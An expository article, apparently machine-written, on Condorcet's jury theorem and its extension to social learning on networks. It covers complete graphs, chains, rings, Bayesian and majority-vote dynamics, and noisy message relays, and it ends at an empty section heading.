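# Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Its Extension from Complete Graphs to Social Networks

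## The jury theorem and the question of networks

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about majority votes on questions that have a right answer. Roughly, if every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a large group that decides by simple majority is almost certain to be right, even when each member does only slightly better than a coin flip. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785 in an essay on probability and collective decisions.

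Condorcet had both trials and elections in mind. In a trial, it is clear enough what a correct decision would be. Swetz and Barnett explain in *Condorcet on the Application of Probability to Voting* that he considered an election's decision correct if it chose the candidate or law that would best serve the common good. He assumed that voters gave their honest judgment of the general interest, which could still be mistaken.

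### The theorem and its assumptions

Take an odd number n of people. Each votes for one of two options, exactly one of which is correct, and each has the same probability p of voting correctly. This probability is the voter's competence. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the n voters are right.

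The theorem has two parts. When p is above one half, P(n) rises each time the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it tends to 1 as n grows. With p = 0.6, a lone voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of three with probability 0.648, of eleven with 0.753, and of a hundred and one with about 0.98. When p is below one half, P(n) falls as the group grows, and the majority in a large group is almost surely wrong. The theorem is stated for odd n only to avoid ties. If a coin toss settles ties, adding a fourth voter to a group of three leaves the probability of a correct decision at 0.648.

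*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) lists the classical assumptions: a choice between two options with an objectively correct answer, common interests, equal competence above one half, independent private signals, sincere voting and simple majority rule. Sincere voting means that people vote for the option they believe correct rather than strategically. Equal competence is probably the easiest assumption to drop. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reports that accuracy still tends to 1 under mild conditions as long as average competence stays above one half.

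Independence is harder to give up, and it is easy to misread. It requires voters' mistakes to be independent, but their votes still tend to agree because they respond to the same fact. Two voters with p = 0.6, for example, vote alike 52 percent of the time. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out that voters who never speak to one another may still have heard the same misleading witness or sat in the same hot room, and so tend to err together. Largely for this reason, they consider it untenable that real electorates approach perfect accuracy as they grow.

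Networks raise a different difficulty because people see how others vote and change their own votes. To isolate this effect, the standard network models keep everyone's starting evidence independent, so any dependence between mistakes comes from watching others.

### From counting votes to watching neighbours

In Condorcet's theorem, a central count of the votes decides the group's verdict. There is no network, and it makes no difference whether any voter hears the result. A network appears when the voters do the counting themselves. Suppose everyone casts a first vote in public, looks at all the other first votes, and adopts the majority view, which is the sensible thing to do if everyone's evidence is equally strong. In the second round, each person then holds the opinion that Condorcet's count would have produced, with the same probability of being right.

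The classical theorem corresponds to a complete network, or clique, in which every person observes every other. Mossel and Tamuz (2010) make this connection explicit in *Making Consensus Tractable*. They study a committee that votes repeatedly in public, and present their result as an extension of Condorcet's theorem to a wider class of private evidence, given at least two rounds of voting.

Most people can observe only a handful of others. Suppose each person sees four neighbours, and p is again 0.6. Someone who pools five first votes (their own and the four they can see) and goes with the majority is right with probability

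10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

The second vote is wrong almost a third of the time regardless of population size, even though a thousand people, let alone a hundred million, together have more than enough evidence to settle the question.

Any further improvement has to come from more rounds of voting. A person's third vote can reflect the first votes of people two steps away, because the neighbours' second votes have responded to them. On a square grid, where everyone observes the people immediately north, south, east and west, there are thirteen first votes within two steps of a person, including the person's own, and twenty-five within three. A person who knew all thirteen would be right with probability 0.771, and one who knew all twenty-five with probability 0.846.

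Those figures are upper limits, because nobody passes the first votes along. A person sees only a neighbour's second vote, a single 0 or 1 that summarises five first votes, and cannot tell whether those five split three to two or were unanimous. The second votes also draw on overlapping evidence. Two adjacent people on the grid each count their own first vote and the other's, so they share two of their five votes. The chance that both are wrong in the second round is 0.159, compared with 0.101 if their second votes were independent. If one of them is wrong, the other is wrong about half the time. Anyone who treats matching second votes as independent evidence will therefore be overconfident.

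### The common setting

Most of the models share a framework described in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey for mathematicians. The state of the world is either 0 or 1, each with probability one half. Each person starts with one private signal. The signals are independent given the state, and they come from one probability distribution if the state is 0 and another if it is 1. From the signal alone, a person can work out a private belief, which is the probability that the state is 1. In the simplest case, the signal is a hint that is right with probability p, so the private belief is either p or 1 − p.

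Signals can also vary in strength. In one of Mossel and Tamuz's examples, a committee is deciding whether to hire someone, and each member interviews the candidate alone. The member's impression is a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 1 if the candidate is good and on −1 if not. An impression of 0.1 makes it 55 percent likely that the candidate is good, and an impression of 2 makes it 98 percent likely. A member with either impression votes to hire, and colleagues see only the vote. This literature usually assumes that people observe one another's actions (here, votes) but not the beliefs behind them. Mossel and Tamuz's reason for not having members simply tell each other everything is that impressions may take too long to explain or be impossible to put into words.

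In each round, everyone votes at the same time, and each person may use their private signal and their neighbours' votes from earlier rounds. No new signals arrive. A person's neighbours are the people they observe, and the number of neighbours is the person's degree. Some links are one-way, as when readers follow a columnist who doesn't know who they are. A network is two-way, or undirected, if every link runs in both directions. A network with one-way links is strongly connected if a path of observation leads from each person to every other. Strong connection is not enough to ensure that information gets around. In *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) give a strongly connected network in which a few prominent people can mislead everybody else, however large the population.

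It remains to say how people turn what they see into a vote, and the literature has several rules.

- A Bayesian person calculates the probability of each state from everything seen so far, allowing for what the neighbours must themselves have seen, and votes for the likelier one. In the basic version the person is myopic, which means ignoring any effect of today's vote on what others will reveal tomorrow.
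- A strategic person does consider that effect, and may vote against a current belief in order to draw out better information later.
- Under local majority voting, or majority dynamics, each person simply adopts the opinion that most neighbours held in the previous round.
- Under DeGroot averaging, which goes back to work by Morris DeGroot in 1974, opinions are numbers between 0 and 1, and each person repeatedly takes a weighted average of the neighbours' numbers.
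- Under copying, which mathematicians know as the voter model, each person picks one neighbour at random and takes over that neighbour's vote.

Modellers disagree about whether to assume that people calculate carefully or follow rules of thumb, and Mossel and Tamuz observe that both camps appeal to simplicity. Those who favour rules of thumb hold that a simple habit is a weaker assumption about people than flawless use of probability theory. Bayesians reply that a modeller who may pick any habit can reverse-engineer any result, so it is better to assume only that people are rational. The behaviour that follows from this assumption can be extremely complicated. Mossel and Tamuz think models of either kind can serve at most as allegories for real networks.

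### Everyone learning and a correct final vote

Condorcet had one measure of success, the verdict of the majority. On a network there are at least two, and they can come apart.

The more demanding standard is asymptotic learning, which occurs if the probability that everyone ends up choosing the correct action tends to 1 as the network grows and the quality of the signals stays constant. This is hard to meet in a large network. Even if each of a million people had only an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending up wrong, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them was wrong. Asymptotic learning requires everyone to settle on the same action, but this isn't sufficient, because a group can settle unanimously on a mistake.

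The weaker standard requires only that a count of everyone's final vote gives the right answer, even if some people stay wrong forever. Mossel and Tamuz use a slightly looser version they call retention of information, which requires that an observer who sees all the final votes and uses them optimally can recover the state with probability tending to 1.

If everyone learns, the final vote is correct. The converse is false, as the five-vote example shows. Suppose a million people on a two-way network, with four neighbours each and p = 0.6, vote only twice. In the second round about 683,000 are right and 317,000 are wrong, so the group is far from learning. Yet the majority of the second votes is almost surely right. Each person's second vote depends on some of the same first votes as the second votes of at most sixteen other people, which keeps the standard deviation of the number of correct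 votes below 2,000. The majority would be wrong only if that number fell more than 180,000 below its average.

A majority count of the first votes would also have been right almost surely, with about 600,000 people on the correct side. Discussion can therefore add very little to the accuracy of the final vote, and it may destroy information that the first votes contained. But for everyone to learn the correct answer, discussion must raise each person's probability of being right from 0.6 to nearly 1. A network can thus keep the majority correct and still have almost no chance of bringing everyone to the correct answer.

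### How the two questions met

Condorcet's theorem was largely forgotten after his death in 1794. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Duncan Black revived it in 1958, and the political scientist Bernard Grofman seems to have coined its present name in 1975. Between those dates, according to Braha and de Aguiar, Kazmann derived it independently. Black himself, however, rejected the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness, and the philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply. In 1965, Brian Barry was perhaps the first political theorist of the century to insist on its importance for democracy.

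The network question came from a separate line of work on whether rational people can keep disagreeing. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If their current estimates are common knowledge between them (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. According to *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2011), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis then showed that two people who keep telling each other their estimates must arrive at the same one, and Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki extended this result to groups on a network.

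Agreement does not guarantee that the shared opinion is accurate. Mossel and Tamuz give an example in which two people each toss a fair coin in private, and the state is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone carries any information about the state, so both people announce a probability of one half and never change it. They agree from the start, although the two coins together would reveal the state. The example works because the signals are not independent given the state, whereas the standard setting assumes that they are.

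*Bayesian learning in social networks* (Gale and Kariv, 2003) posed the question in nearly its present form. In the model, people see only the actions of those they are linked to, and may change their own action at each date. Under a connectedness condition, their actions eventually become uniform. Gale and Kariv also asked whether the common action would be the one people would choose if all the private signals were public, and saw no reason why it should be. Mossel and colleagues later showed that in large groups it almost always is, if the links are two-way and private beliefs are spread smoothly enough to rule out exact ties. Until then, the only proof had been for the complete network, where everyone sees every vote and the calculations are much simpler.

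## The complete network, where everyone sees every vote

The two parts of Condorcet's theorem, growth and the limit, need separate proofs. Both carry over directly to a complete network, where each voter can see and count all the votes.

### Adding two voters

Suppose two people join a group of n = 2m + 1 people who vote independently, each right with probability p. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the margin was one vote and they both vote with the losing side. This happens when the original majority was right and both newcomers are wrong, or when it was wrong and both are right.

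- The group was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right. This has probability C(n, m) · pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ · p².
- The group was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. This has probability C(n, m) · pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ · (1 − p)².

Verdicts rescued minus verdicts spoiled gives the change in accuracy:

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. When a group of competent voters is split by one vote, the majority is right more often than wrong, by 3 to 2 if p = 0.6, so there are more correct verdicts for the newcomers to overturn than wrong ones. But at the same p, the newcomers are both right more often than both wrong by 9 to 4, which more than makes up for it.

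At p = 0.6, the first pair of added voters raises the majority's accuracy by 0.048, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.028. The gains keep shrinking, but Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, show that they sum to exactly 1 − p, so accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

### How fast the error vanishes

The law of large numbers gives a quicker proof of the limit. In a large group the share of correct votes is almost certainly close to p, and if p is above one half, that share is a majority. Finding how large the group must be requires a bound on the error.

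Start a score at 1. Multiply it by r = √(p/(1 − p)) for every wrong vote and divide it by r for every right one. If the majority is wrong, the score ends above 1. On average, each vote multiplies the score by

p/r + (1 − p)r = 2√(p(1 − p)),

which is less than 1 (about 0.98 when p = 0.6). Because the votes are independent, the average final score is this number raised to the power n. A positive quantity exceeds 1 with a probability no greater than its average, so

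P(majority wrong) ≤ [2√(p(1 − p))]ⁿ ≤ e^(−2n(p − ½)²).

The second inequality holds because 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(p − ½)², and 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The right-hand side is Hoeffding's bound, which equals e^(−0.02n) when p = 0.6.

| Voters | Majority right | Majority wrong | Hoeffding's bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.942 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.905 |
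| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.133 |

The bound is nearly useless for a handful of people and still loose for a hundred, but with 1,001 voters it puts the error at most at about two in a billion. Chebyshev's inequality, which Shteingart and colleagues use to prove the same limit, guarantees only an error below 2.4 percent at that size. Hoeffding's bound falls more slowly when voters are less competent. Bringing it below 1 percent takes 231 voters at p = 0.6 and about 23,000 at p = 0.51.

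### Voters of unequal competence

The same argument works when competences differ. A voter with competence pᵢ multiplies the score on average by pᵢ/r + (1 − pᵢ)r. This factor is linear in pᵢ, so the average competence determines the average factor, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal. Hoeffding's bound therefore holds with the average competence in place of p. If the average stays above one half by some fixed amount, accuracy tends to 1, even if many voters do worse than a coin flip. Grofman, Owen and Feld announced this version in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983) and later published a proof in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*.

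Group accuracy can still approach 1 if average competence falls towards one half as the group grows, provided that the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/√n (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024, *More, better or different?*). A gap of exactly 1/√n is too small, because accuracy levels off near 0.977 if all n voters have competence ½ + 1/√n. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact condition for accuracy to approach 1. Except in groups where more than half the members are infallible, the expected number of correct votes must exceed n/2 by a multiple of its standard deviation that grows without bound.

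Accuracy no longer has to rise with every addition. If two people with competence 0.6 join one person with competence 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so the expert did better alone. As more people with competence 0.6 join, the majority overtakes the expert only once there are thirty-two of them. If the newcomers get steadily worse, it may never overtake the expert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accuracy can fall as low as one half if the newcomers' competence approaches one half fast enough.

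In a small group, an average competence above one half doesn't guarantee that the majority is right more often than not. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but the majority is correct with probability 0.482. With three voters at 0.52 each, the probability would be 0.530. The example is an exception to Arrhenius and Markström's statement that, for a given average above one half, equal competences make the majority least accurate. Grofman and colleagues' version of the statement requires the expected number of correct votes to exceed half the group size by about 0.4.

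The expert in these examples loses out because a simple majority gives every vote the same weight. If the competences are known, Bayes' rule supplies better weights. With both states equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of state 1 are the product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over everyone who voted 1, divided by the same product over everyone who voted 0. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule is therefore to give each voter the weight

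wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

known as the log-odds, and to choose the side with the larger total. With natural logarithms, competence 0.9 earns a weight of 2.20 and competence 0.6 a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker voters to overrule one expert. A voter with competence 0.4 gets −0.41, which means that the vote counts for the other side.

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers a group with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either expert alone is right with probability 0.900, a simple majority with probability 0.877 and the weighted vote with probability 0.927. Under the weighted vote, the two experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. Each person's weight depends only on their own competence, but their influence on the outcome also depends on the competences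 of the others. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to always follow the third person. If the first person's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

When all voters are equally competent, their votes have equal weight and the rule reduces to a simple majority. For a given competence p, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead. At p = 0.6, a five-vote lead gives odds of 7.6 to 1, whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 53 to 48.

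Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, bound the optimal rule's probability of error. Let Φ be the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over all voters. The probability of error is at most e^(−Φ/2), and a matching lower bound implies that it approaches zero only if Φ grows without limit. These results assume that the voters' competences are known. If they have to be estimated from track records, no single rule is best for every possible set of competences. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious rule that weights each voter by their share of correct past answers minus one half.

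### When a single count misleads

So far each voter's chance of being right has been the same in both states of the world, but it can differ. Mossel and Tamuz describe a hiring committee whose candidates have already passed a first screening. A good candidate (state 1) makes a favourable impression on each interviewer with probability 0.9, and a bad one (state 0) does so with probability 0.6.

An interviewer with a favourable impression should think it 60 percent likely that the candidate is good, and one with an unfavourable impression should think it 20 percent likely. Everyone therefore votes according to their impression. They are right 90 percent of the time when the candidate is good and 40 percent of the time when the candidate is bad, which averages 65 percent. But when the candidate is bad, about 60 percent of a large committee votes to hire, so the majority is almost surely wrong.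 The majority's overall accuracy therefore falls towards one half as the committee grows. A committee of 101 is right 51 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a single interviewer.

The example does not contradict Condorcet's theorem, because it violates the theorem's independence assumption. The interviewers' errors are independent given the state, but not overall. Two interviewers are both right with probability 0.485, compared with 0.42 if their errors were fully independent. When signals are independent only given the state, as in the network models, competence has to exceed one half in each state separately.

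The first vote still contains ample evidence, because a good candidate should get about 90 percent of the votes and a bad one only about 60 percent. By Bayes' rule, each vote to hire adds log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 to the log-odds that the candidate is good, and each vote to reject subtracts 1.39. The two balance when about 77 percent vote to hire. If the 101 interviewers see the count and vote again on this basis, they all vote the same way and are wrong about once in ten thousand cases. They need to know the figures 0.9 and 0.6, because someone who knows only that interviewers are usually right would go along with a 60 percent majority.

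### Voting until everyone agrees

Mossel and Tamuz prove that this repair works in general for myopic Bayesians if private beliefs are non-atomic (spread smoothly enough to rule out exact ties). In a large enough group of n people, everyone is then right in the second round with probability greater than 1 − e^(−Cn), where C is a positive constant that depends on the signals but not on n.

To see why, suppose the state is 1 and consider one member before the second vote. Let α₁ be the probability that a colleague's first vote is 1 in state 1, and α₀ the probability that it is 1 in state 0. Each colleague who voted 1 adds log(α₁/α₀) to the member's log-odds for state 1, and each who voted 0 adds log((1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀)), a negative number. The average contribution, D, is positive whenever α₁ and α₀ differ, and is 0.23 in the hiring example. Together, the n − 1 colleagues contribute (n − 1)D on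 average, and by Hoeffding's bound the probability that they contribute less than half of that falls exponentially with n.

The member could still vote wrongly because of a very misleading private signal, one with log-odds below −(n − 1)D/2. A signal with log-odds below −c is more than eᶜ times as likely in state 0 as in state 1, so its probability in state 1 is less than e^(−c). Each member's chance of error is therefore exponentially small in n. Summing over all n members multiplies this chance by n, and the total still shrinks exponentially as n grows.

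More rounds can't lower anyone's probability of being right, since a member can always repeat the previous vote. They also bring the whole group to agreement with probability 1, whatever its size. If disagreement went on forever, either the public evidence would keep favoring one answer while somebody kept voting against it, or it would approach an exact balance. In the first case, each dissenting vote would show that the dissenter's signal was more extreme than colleagues had estimated, by at least the strength of that public evidence, and their estimates can't keep changing by that much forever. In the second case, each further vote would narrow down the voter's signal until the members had no reason left to disagree.

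For example, suppose a committee has two members, Anna and Ben, whose impressions come from the normal distributions described earlier, centred on 1 and −1, so that an impression of w has log-odds 2w. Anna's impression is 2 and Ben's is −1, so in the first round Anna votes to hire and Ben votes to reject. Anna's vote adds 1.67 to Ben's log-odds, which brings him to −2 + 1.67 = −0.33, and he votes to reject again. Ben's vote subtracts the same amount from Anna's, which leaves her at 4 − 1.67 = 2.33, and she votes to hire again. Ben can now infer that her impression is above 0.83, because otherwise she would have switched. Knowing this adds 2.83 to his original −2, which brings him to 0.83, and in the third round he votes to hire. Anna does too, so they agree on the decision that their pooled impressions support.

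The efficient algorithm of Mossel and Tamuz generalises Ben's reasoning. Each member keeps a lower and an upper bound on every colleague's signal. A vote for 1 can raise the lower bound, and a vote for 0 can reduce the upper bound. To decide how to vote, the member converts each pair of bounds into log-odds and adds these to the log-odds of their own signal. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of people times the number of rounds.

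The agreed decision isn't always the one that the pooled signals would support. Mossel and Tamuz note that one can construct cases where stronger evidence for 1 changes the group's agreement from 1 to 0. Voters also can't learn from each other unless the first votes depend on the voters' signals. If the prior probability of state 1 is 0.9 and each signal is right with probability 0.51, everyone votes 1 whatever their signal, so the group agrees at once and learns nothing.

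### Where the proofs rely on the complete network

The exponential bounds hold only if the number of independent votes each person sees grows with the population. A person with four neighbours instead of n − 1 receives first-round evidence that averages 4D, regardless of the population's size. At p = 0.6 that is about 0.32 in log-odds, less than the weight of a single vote.

In a complete network, everyone sees all the first votes, so a colleague's second vote can reveal only how strong that colleague's own signal was. In a sparser network, the second vote also reflects votes that the observer can't see, mixed with votes that the observer has already counted. The algorithm also depends on everyone seeing the same votes. Ben can work out the impression at which Anna would have switched because he knows everything she knows except her impression. No efficient method is known for networks without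 that shared view.

But even when everyone sees every vote, they can all end up wrong if they copy one random colleague at a time, or if they each vote once, in sequence.

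## Chains and rings, where wrong votes persist

In a chain, people stand in a line and each observes only their immediate neighbors. Every link is two-way, so the network is strongly connected. Mossel and colleagues use a chain to show that strong connectedness isn't enough for asymptotic learning. The people in their example are myopic Bayesians with perfect memories, yet a long chain will almost certainly contain some who stay wrong forever.

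### Why matching neighbours never change their votes

In the example, each person's signal is a 0 or a 1 that matches the state with probability 2/3. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced votes according to their own signal. (The heading of the appendix with the example calls the private beliefs non-atomic, but this is a slip. They take only two values, 1/3 and 2/3, so exact ties are common.)

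Mossel and colleagues claim that anyone with at least one neighbour who received the same signal will vote for that signal in every round. They leave the proof as an exercise. Because all signals are equally accurate, counting them is enough.

Suppose Clara and her right-hand neighbour David both received the signal 1, and suppose everyone with a matching neighbour has so far voted according to their signal, as is true in the first round. David would have kept voting 1 whatever the people beyond him did, so Clara has learned only his signal from the right. For the same reason, evidence from the left reaches her only from as far away as the nearest pair of neighbours whose signals match each other.

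If Clara's left-hand neighbour also has a 1, that signal supports her vote. Otherwise the signals to her left alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 until one repeats. An alternating run that starts with 0 has at most one more 0 than 1s, and the repeated signal can add another 0. The left side can therefore have at most two more 0s than 1s, and Clara and David have two 1s between them. Clara may not know which run of signals she faces, but in every case that fits what she has seen, 1 is at least as likely as 0, so she votes 1 again. The same reasoning applies to everyone else with a matching neighbour, and so to every later round.

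A person in the interior of the chain is therefore wrong forever if their own signal and at least one neighbour's are wrong. The probability of this is

1/3 × (1 − (2/3)²) = 5/27,

or about 19 percent, however long the chain. Better signals make such errors rarer but don't eliminate them. With competence p the probability is (1 − p)(1 − p²), which is still about 2 percent at p = 0.9.

The chance that everyone ends up right therefore tends to 0 as the chain grows. A chain of n people contains n/2 separate pairs of neighbours. Each pair independently has a 1/9 chance of receiving two wrong signals, and if it does, both members keep voting wrong. So the probability that everyone ends up right is at most (8/9)^(n/2), which is below 0.3 percent for a hundred people.

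### The role of ties

A survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), describes a chain of four people in which the first two have one signal and the last two have the other, which happens about 10 percent of the time at p = 2/3. Suppose the signals are 0, 0, 1, 1. Nobody changes their vote in the second round, so the second person can infer that the fourth person's signal is 1, because otherwise the third person would have been outnumbered and switched. The second person now knows of two signals each way and is indifferent, as is the third, and both stick to their own signals.

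The first person sees only a neighbour who keeps voting 0, as the neighbour would have done whatever the last two signals were. The first person still puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of 0, while the fourth puts them at 4 to 1 in favour of 1. They disagree permanently, and neither knows that their neighbour considers 0 and 1 equally likely.

Neighbours who disagree forever must be indifferent in this way. The survey explains this with what economists call the imitation principle. Anyone can do as well as a neighbour by copying the neighbour's previous vote, so in the long run nobody is less accurate than the people they observe. In a strongly connected network, everyone is therefore equally accurate in the long run. If you were confident that your neighbour's settled vote was probably wrong, you would be more accurate than your neighbour, which contradicts this.

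The example needs exact ties. Ties disappear if private beliefs are spread smoothly, and large two-way networks then do learn. It is less clear what would happen if people kept their yes-or-no signals but broke ties differently. Someone who is tied is right half the time whichever way they vote, so a new rule could help only through what it reveals to others. If tied people tossed a coin, the first person in the chain of four might see the second one waver and realise there was evidence on the other side. Mossel and colleagues conjecture that no other tie-breaking rule, including a random one, would produce asymptotic learning on the chain. Mossel and Tamuz repeat the conjecture in their later survey, and nobody appears to have proved or refuted it since.

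### A ring under majority voting

Joining the ends of a chain makes a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Suppose people follow majority dynamics instead of Bayes' rule. Two neighbours might disagree, so each person also counts their own previous vote and adopts the majority of the three.

Neighbours who vote alike again lock each other in, since each of them always sees at least two votes out of three for their current opinion. Votes can change only where they alternate. Here is one such stretch, with a matching pair at each end:

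| Round | Votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

The blocks at the two ends each grow by one person per round until they meet, after which no one changes their vote. If the two ends hold the same opinion, everyone in the stretch adopts it. For example, 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 becomes 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 and then all 1s.

Each person therefore ends up with the first vote of the nearest person who started in a matching pair. If two such people are equally near, one on each side, they have the same vote because the votes between them alternate.

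This gives the probability that a person on a long ring ends up right. Write q for 1 − p, and suppose the nearest member of a matching pair is k steps away and right. The votes from k steps on one side to k steps on the other then alternate, with right votes at both ends, which has probability pᵏ⁺¹qᵏ. At least one of the two people just outside this stretch must also be right, which has probability 1 − q². Adding up over all distances gives

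p(1 − q²)(1 + pq + (pq)² + …) = p(1 − q²)/(1 − pq) = (2p² − p³)/(1 − p + p²).

Fukś and Gómez Soto (2013), in *Exponential convergence to equilibrium in cellular automata asymptotically emulating identity*, studied the same rule on an infinite line. They inferred this formula from a pattern in computer-generated polynomials and stated it as a conjecture, which the sum over distances proves.

At p = 2/3 the formula gives a limiting accuracy of 16/21, or 0.762, so almost a quarter of the people stay wrong. Most of the improvement comes in the second round, when accuracy rises from 0.667 to 0.741. The third round raises it to 0.757. At p = 0.6, repeated voting on a ring has a limit of 0.663, which is lower than the 0.683 that people reach by looking once at four neighbours.

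On a ring of a thousand people with p = 2/3, about 238 end up wrong. They form about 63 separate blocks averaging just under four people, while the blocks of people who are right average twelve. On average, at least 5/27 of Bayesians on a ring would also stay wrong forever, because their second votes are the same majorities of three and matching neighbours lock in just as they do on the chain.

The final count is still almost surely right on a large ring, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a million people with four neighbours each. Each final vote depends almost entirely on nearby first votes, so the number of right votes stays close to its average of 16n/21. The chance that the nearest member of a matching pair is k or more steps away is (pq)ᵏ, or about three in ten million for ten steps. *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (Mossel, Neeman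 and Tamuz, 2012) proves that the final count is also almost surely right in any large network where all voters occupy equivalent positions.

With only two neighbours, a person can stay wrong as long as one of them shares the wrong vote. Neither majority voting nor the habit of falling back on one's own signal is to blame. *Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees* (2011) considers infinite branching networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, at least five. There the probability of error can fall doubly exponentially, both for Bayesians and under majority voting, so the number of rounds needed to reduce it to ε grows only like log log(1/ε). The simulated Bayesians in that paper also break ties in favour of their own signals.

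### Messages relayed over long distances

Evidence stops spreading along the chain because people reveal only their votes. If they instead forwarded every signal perfectly, everyone would eventually have all the signals and could work out Condorcet's majority for themselves. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies imperfect forwarding, as in the children's game of telephone.

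In their model, a listener hears about the state through many separate relays, each T steps long. At every step, a 0 turns into a 1 with probability a, and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability b, both below one half. The first step is the source's observation of the state, which is subject to the same errors. Messages can also get lost. In the basic version, each step passes a message on with probability s, whatever its content. The listener is an ideal Bayesian and knows the length of the relays.

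Errors of this size are realistic. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of social media memes by Lada Adamic and others, in which users reposted one meme more than 470,000 times, with a mutation rate of around 11 percent.

Let M = 1 − a − b and ρ = a/(a + b). A message that survives T steps is a 1 with probability

- ρ + (1 − ρ)Mᵀ if the state is 1,
- ρ − ρMᵀ if the state is 0.

The two probabilities differ by Mᵀ. As T grows, both approach ρ, which depends on the error rates and not on the state. If a and b are both 0.1, the difference is 0.107 after ten steps and 0.012 after twenty.

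A listener who knows a and b can make up for this with numbers. Among m surviving messages, the state shifts the expected number of 1s by mMᵀ, while chance variation is of the order of √m. The shift stands out only if m is much larger than 1/M²ᵀ. Since a share sᵀ of the messages survives, the number of sources must be much larger than

1/(sᵀM²ᵀ).

Jackson and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp. As the relays get longer, a listener whose number of sources grows faster than the threshold becomes certain of the truth, and one whose number grows more slowly learns nothing. With error rates of 0.1 and no losses, the threshold is about 87 sources at ten steps and 7,500 at twenty. If one message in ten also gets lost at each step, the threshold at twenty steps is about 62,000. The threshold grows exponentially with distance, but so can the number of sources in a network where everyone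 hears from enough people.

Slight uncertainty about the error rates makes it hard for the listener to infer the state. Suppose the state is 1, both rates are 0.1 and the relays have twenty steps. Over a huge number of messages, the listener finds that 50.6 percent are 1s. But they would expect the same percentage if the state were 0, with a about 0.102 and b about 0.098, so more messages can't help. Unless the listener can rule out those rates on other grounds, they have hardly any reason to prefer one state to the other.

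The two explanations are easier to tell apart closer to the sources. After five steps, 66.4 percent of the messages would be 1s. If the state were 0, getting that percentage with the same overall error rate would require a to be about 0.197 and b about 0.003. Someone who is fairly confident that both rates are near 0.1 can therefore conclude that the state is 1.

The general theorem concerns a listener whose uncertainty about ρ is spread continuously over some interval. However narrow the interval, and however many sources there are, the listener's final probability for state 1 tends to the prior probability as the relays get longer. A version of the result appeared in *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), by the same three economists. The result depends on uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates, not about their size. A listener who knows that the rates are equal can go with the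 majority of a large number of messages, because 1s outnumber 0s on average only if the state is 1.

People may also be more likely to pass on one kind of message than the other, as when researchers share significant results but not the rest. The number of messages that arrive is then itself evidence about the state. If 1s are more likely to be forwarded, the arrival of a message favours state 1, and this effect does not fade with distance even though the message's content becomes worthless. But the number that arrive also depends on how often 0s have turned into 1s along the way. Jackson and colleagues argue, less formally than for the main theorem, that slight uncertainty about the ratio of the error rates again outweighs the evidence about the state.

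Rational people with the same prior can therefore go on disagreeing. Those near the sources learn the truth, while those far away barely change their initial beliefs. The agreement theorems of Aumann and his successors don't rule this out, because they assume that people learn one another's estimates exactly, and here any exchange of estimates would be noisy too. Distant listeners could do better if they knew how far each message had travelled. They could then compare messages that had taken T steps with others that had taken T + 1, see how the proportion of 1s changes with distance, and use this to narrow down the error rates.

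## The grid and other two-way networks, where large groups learn

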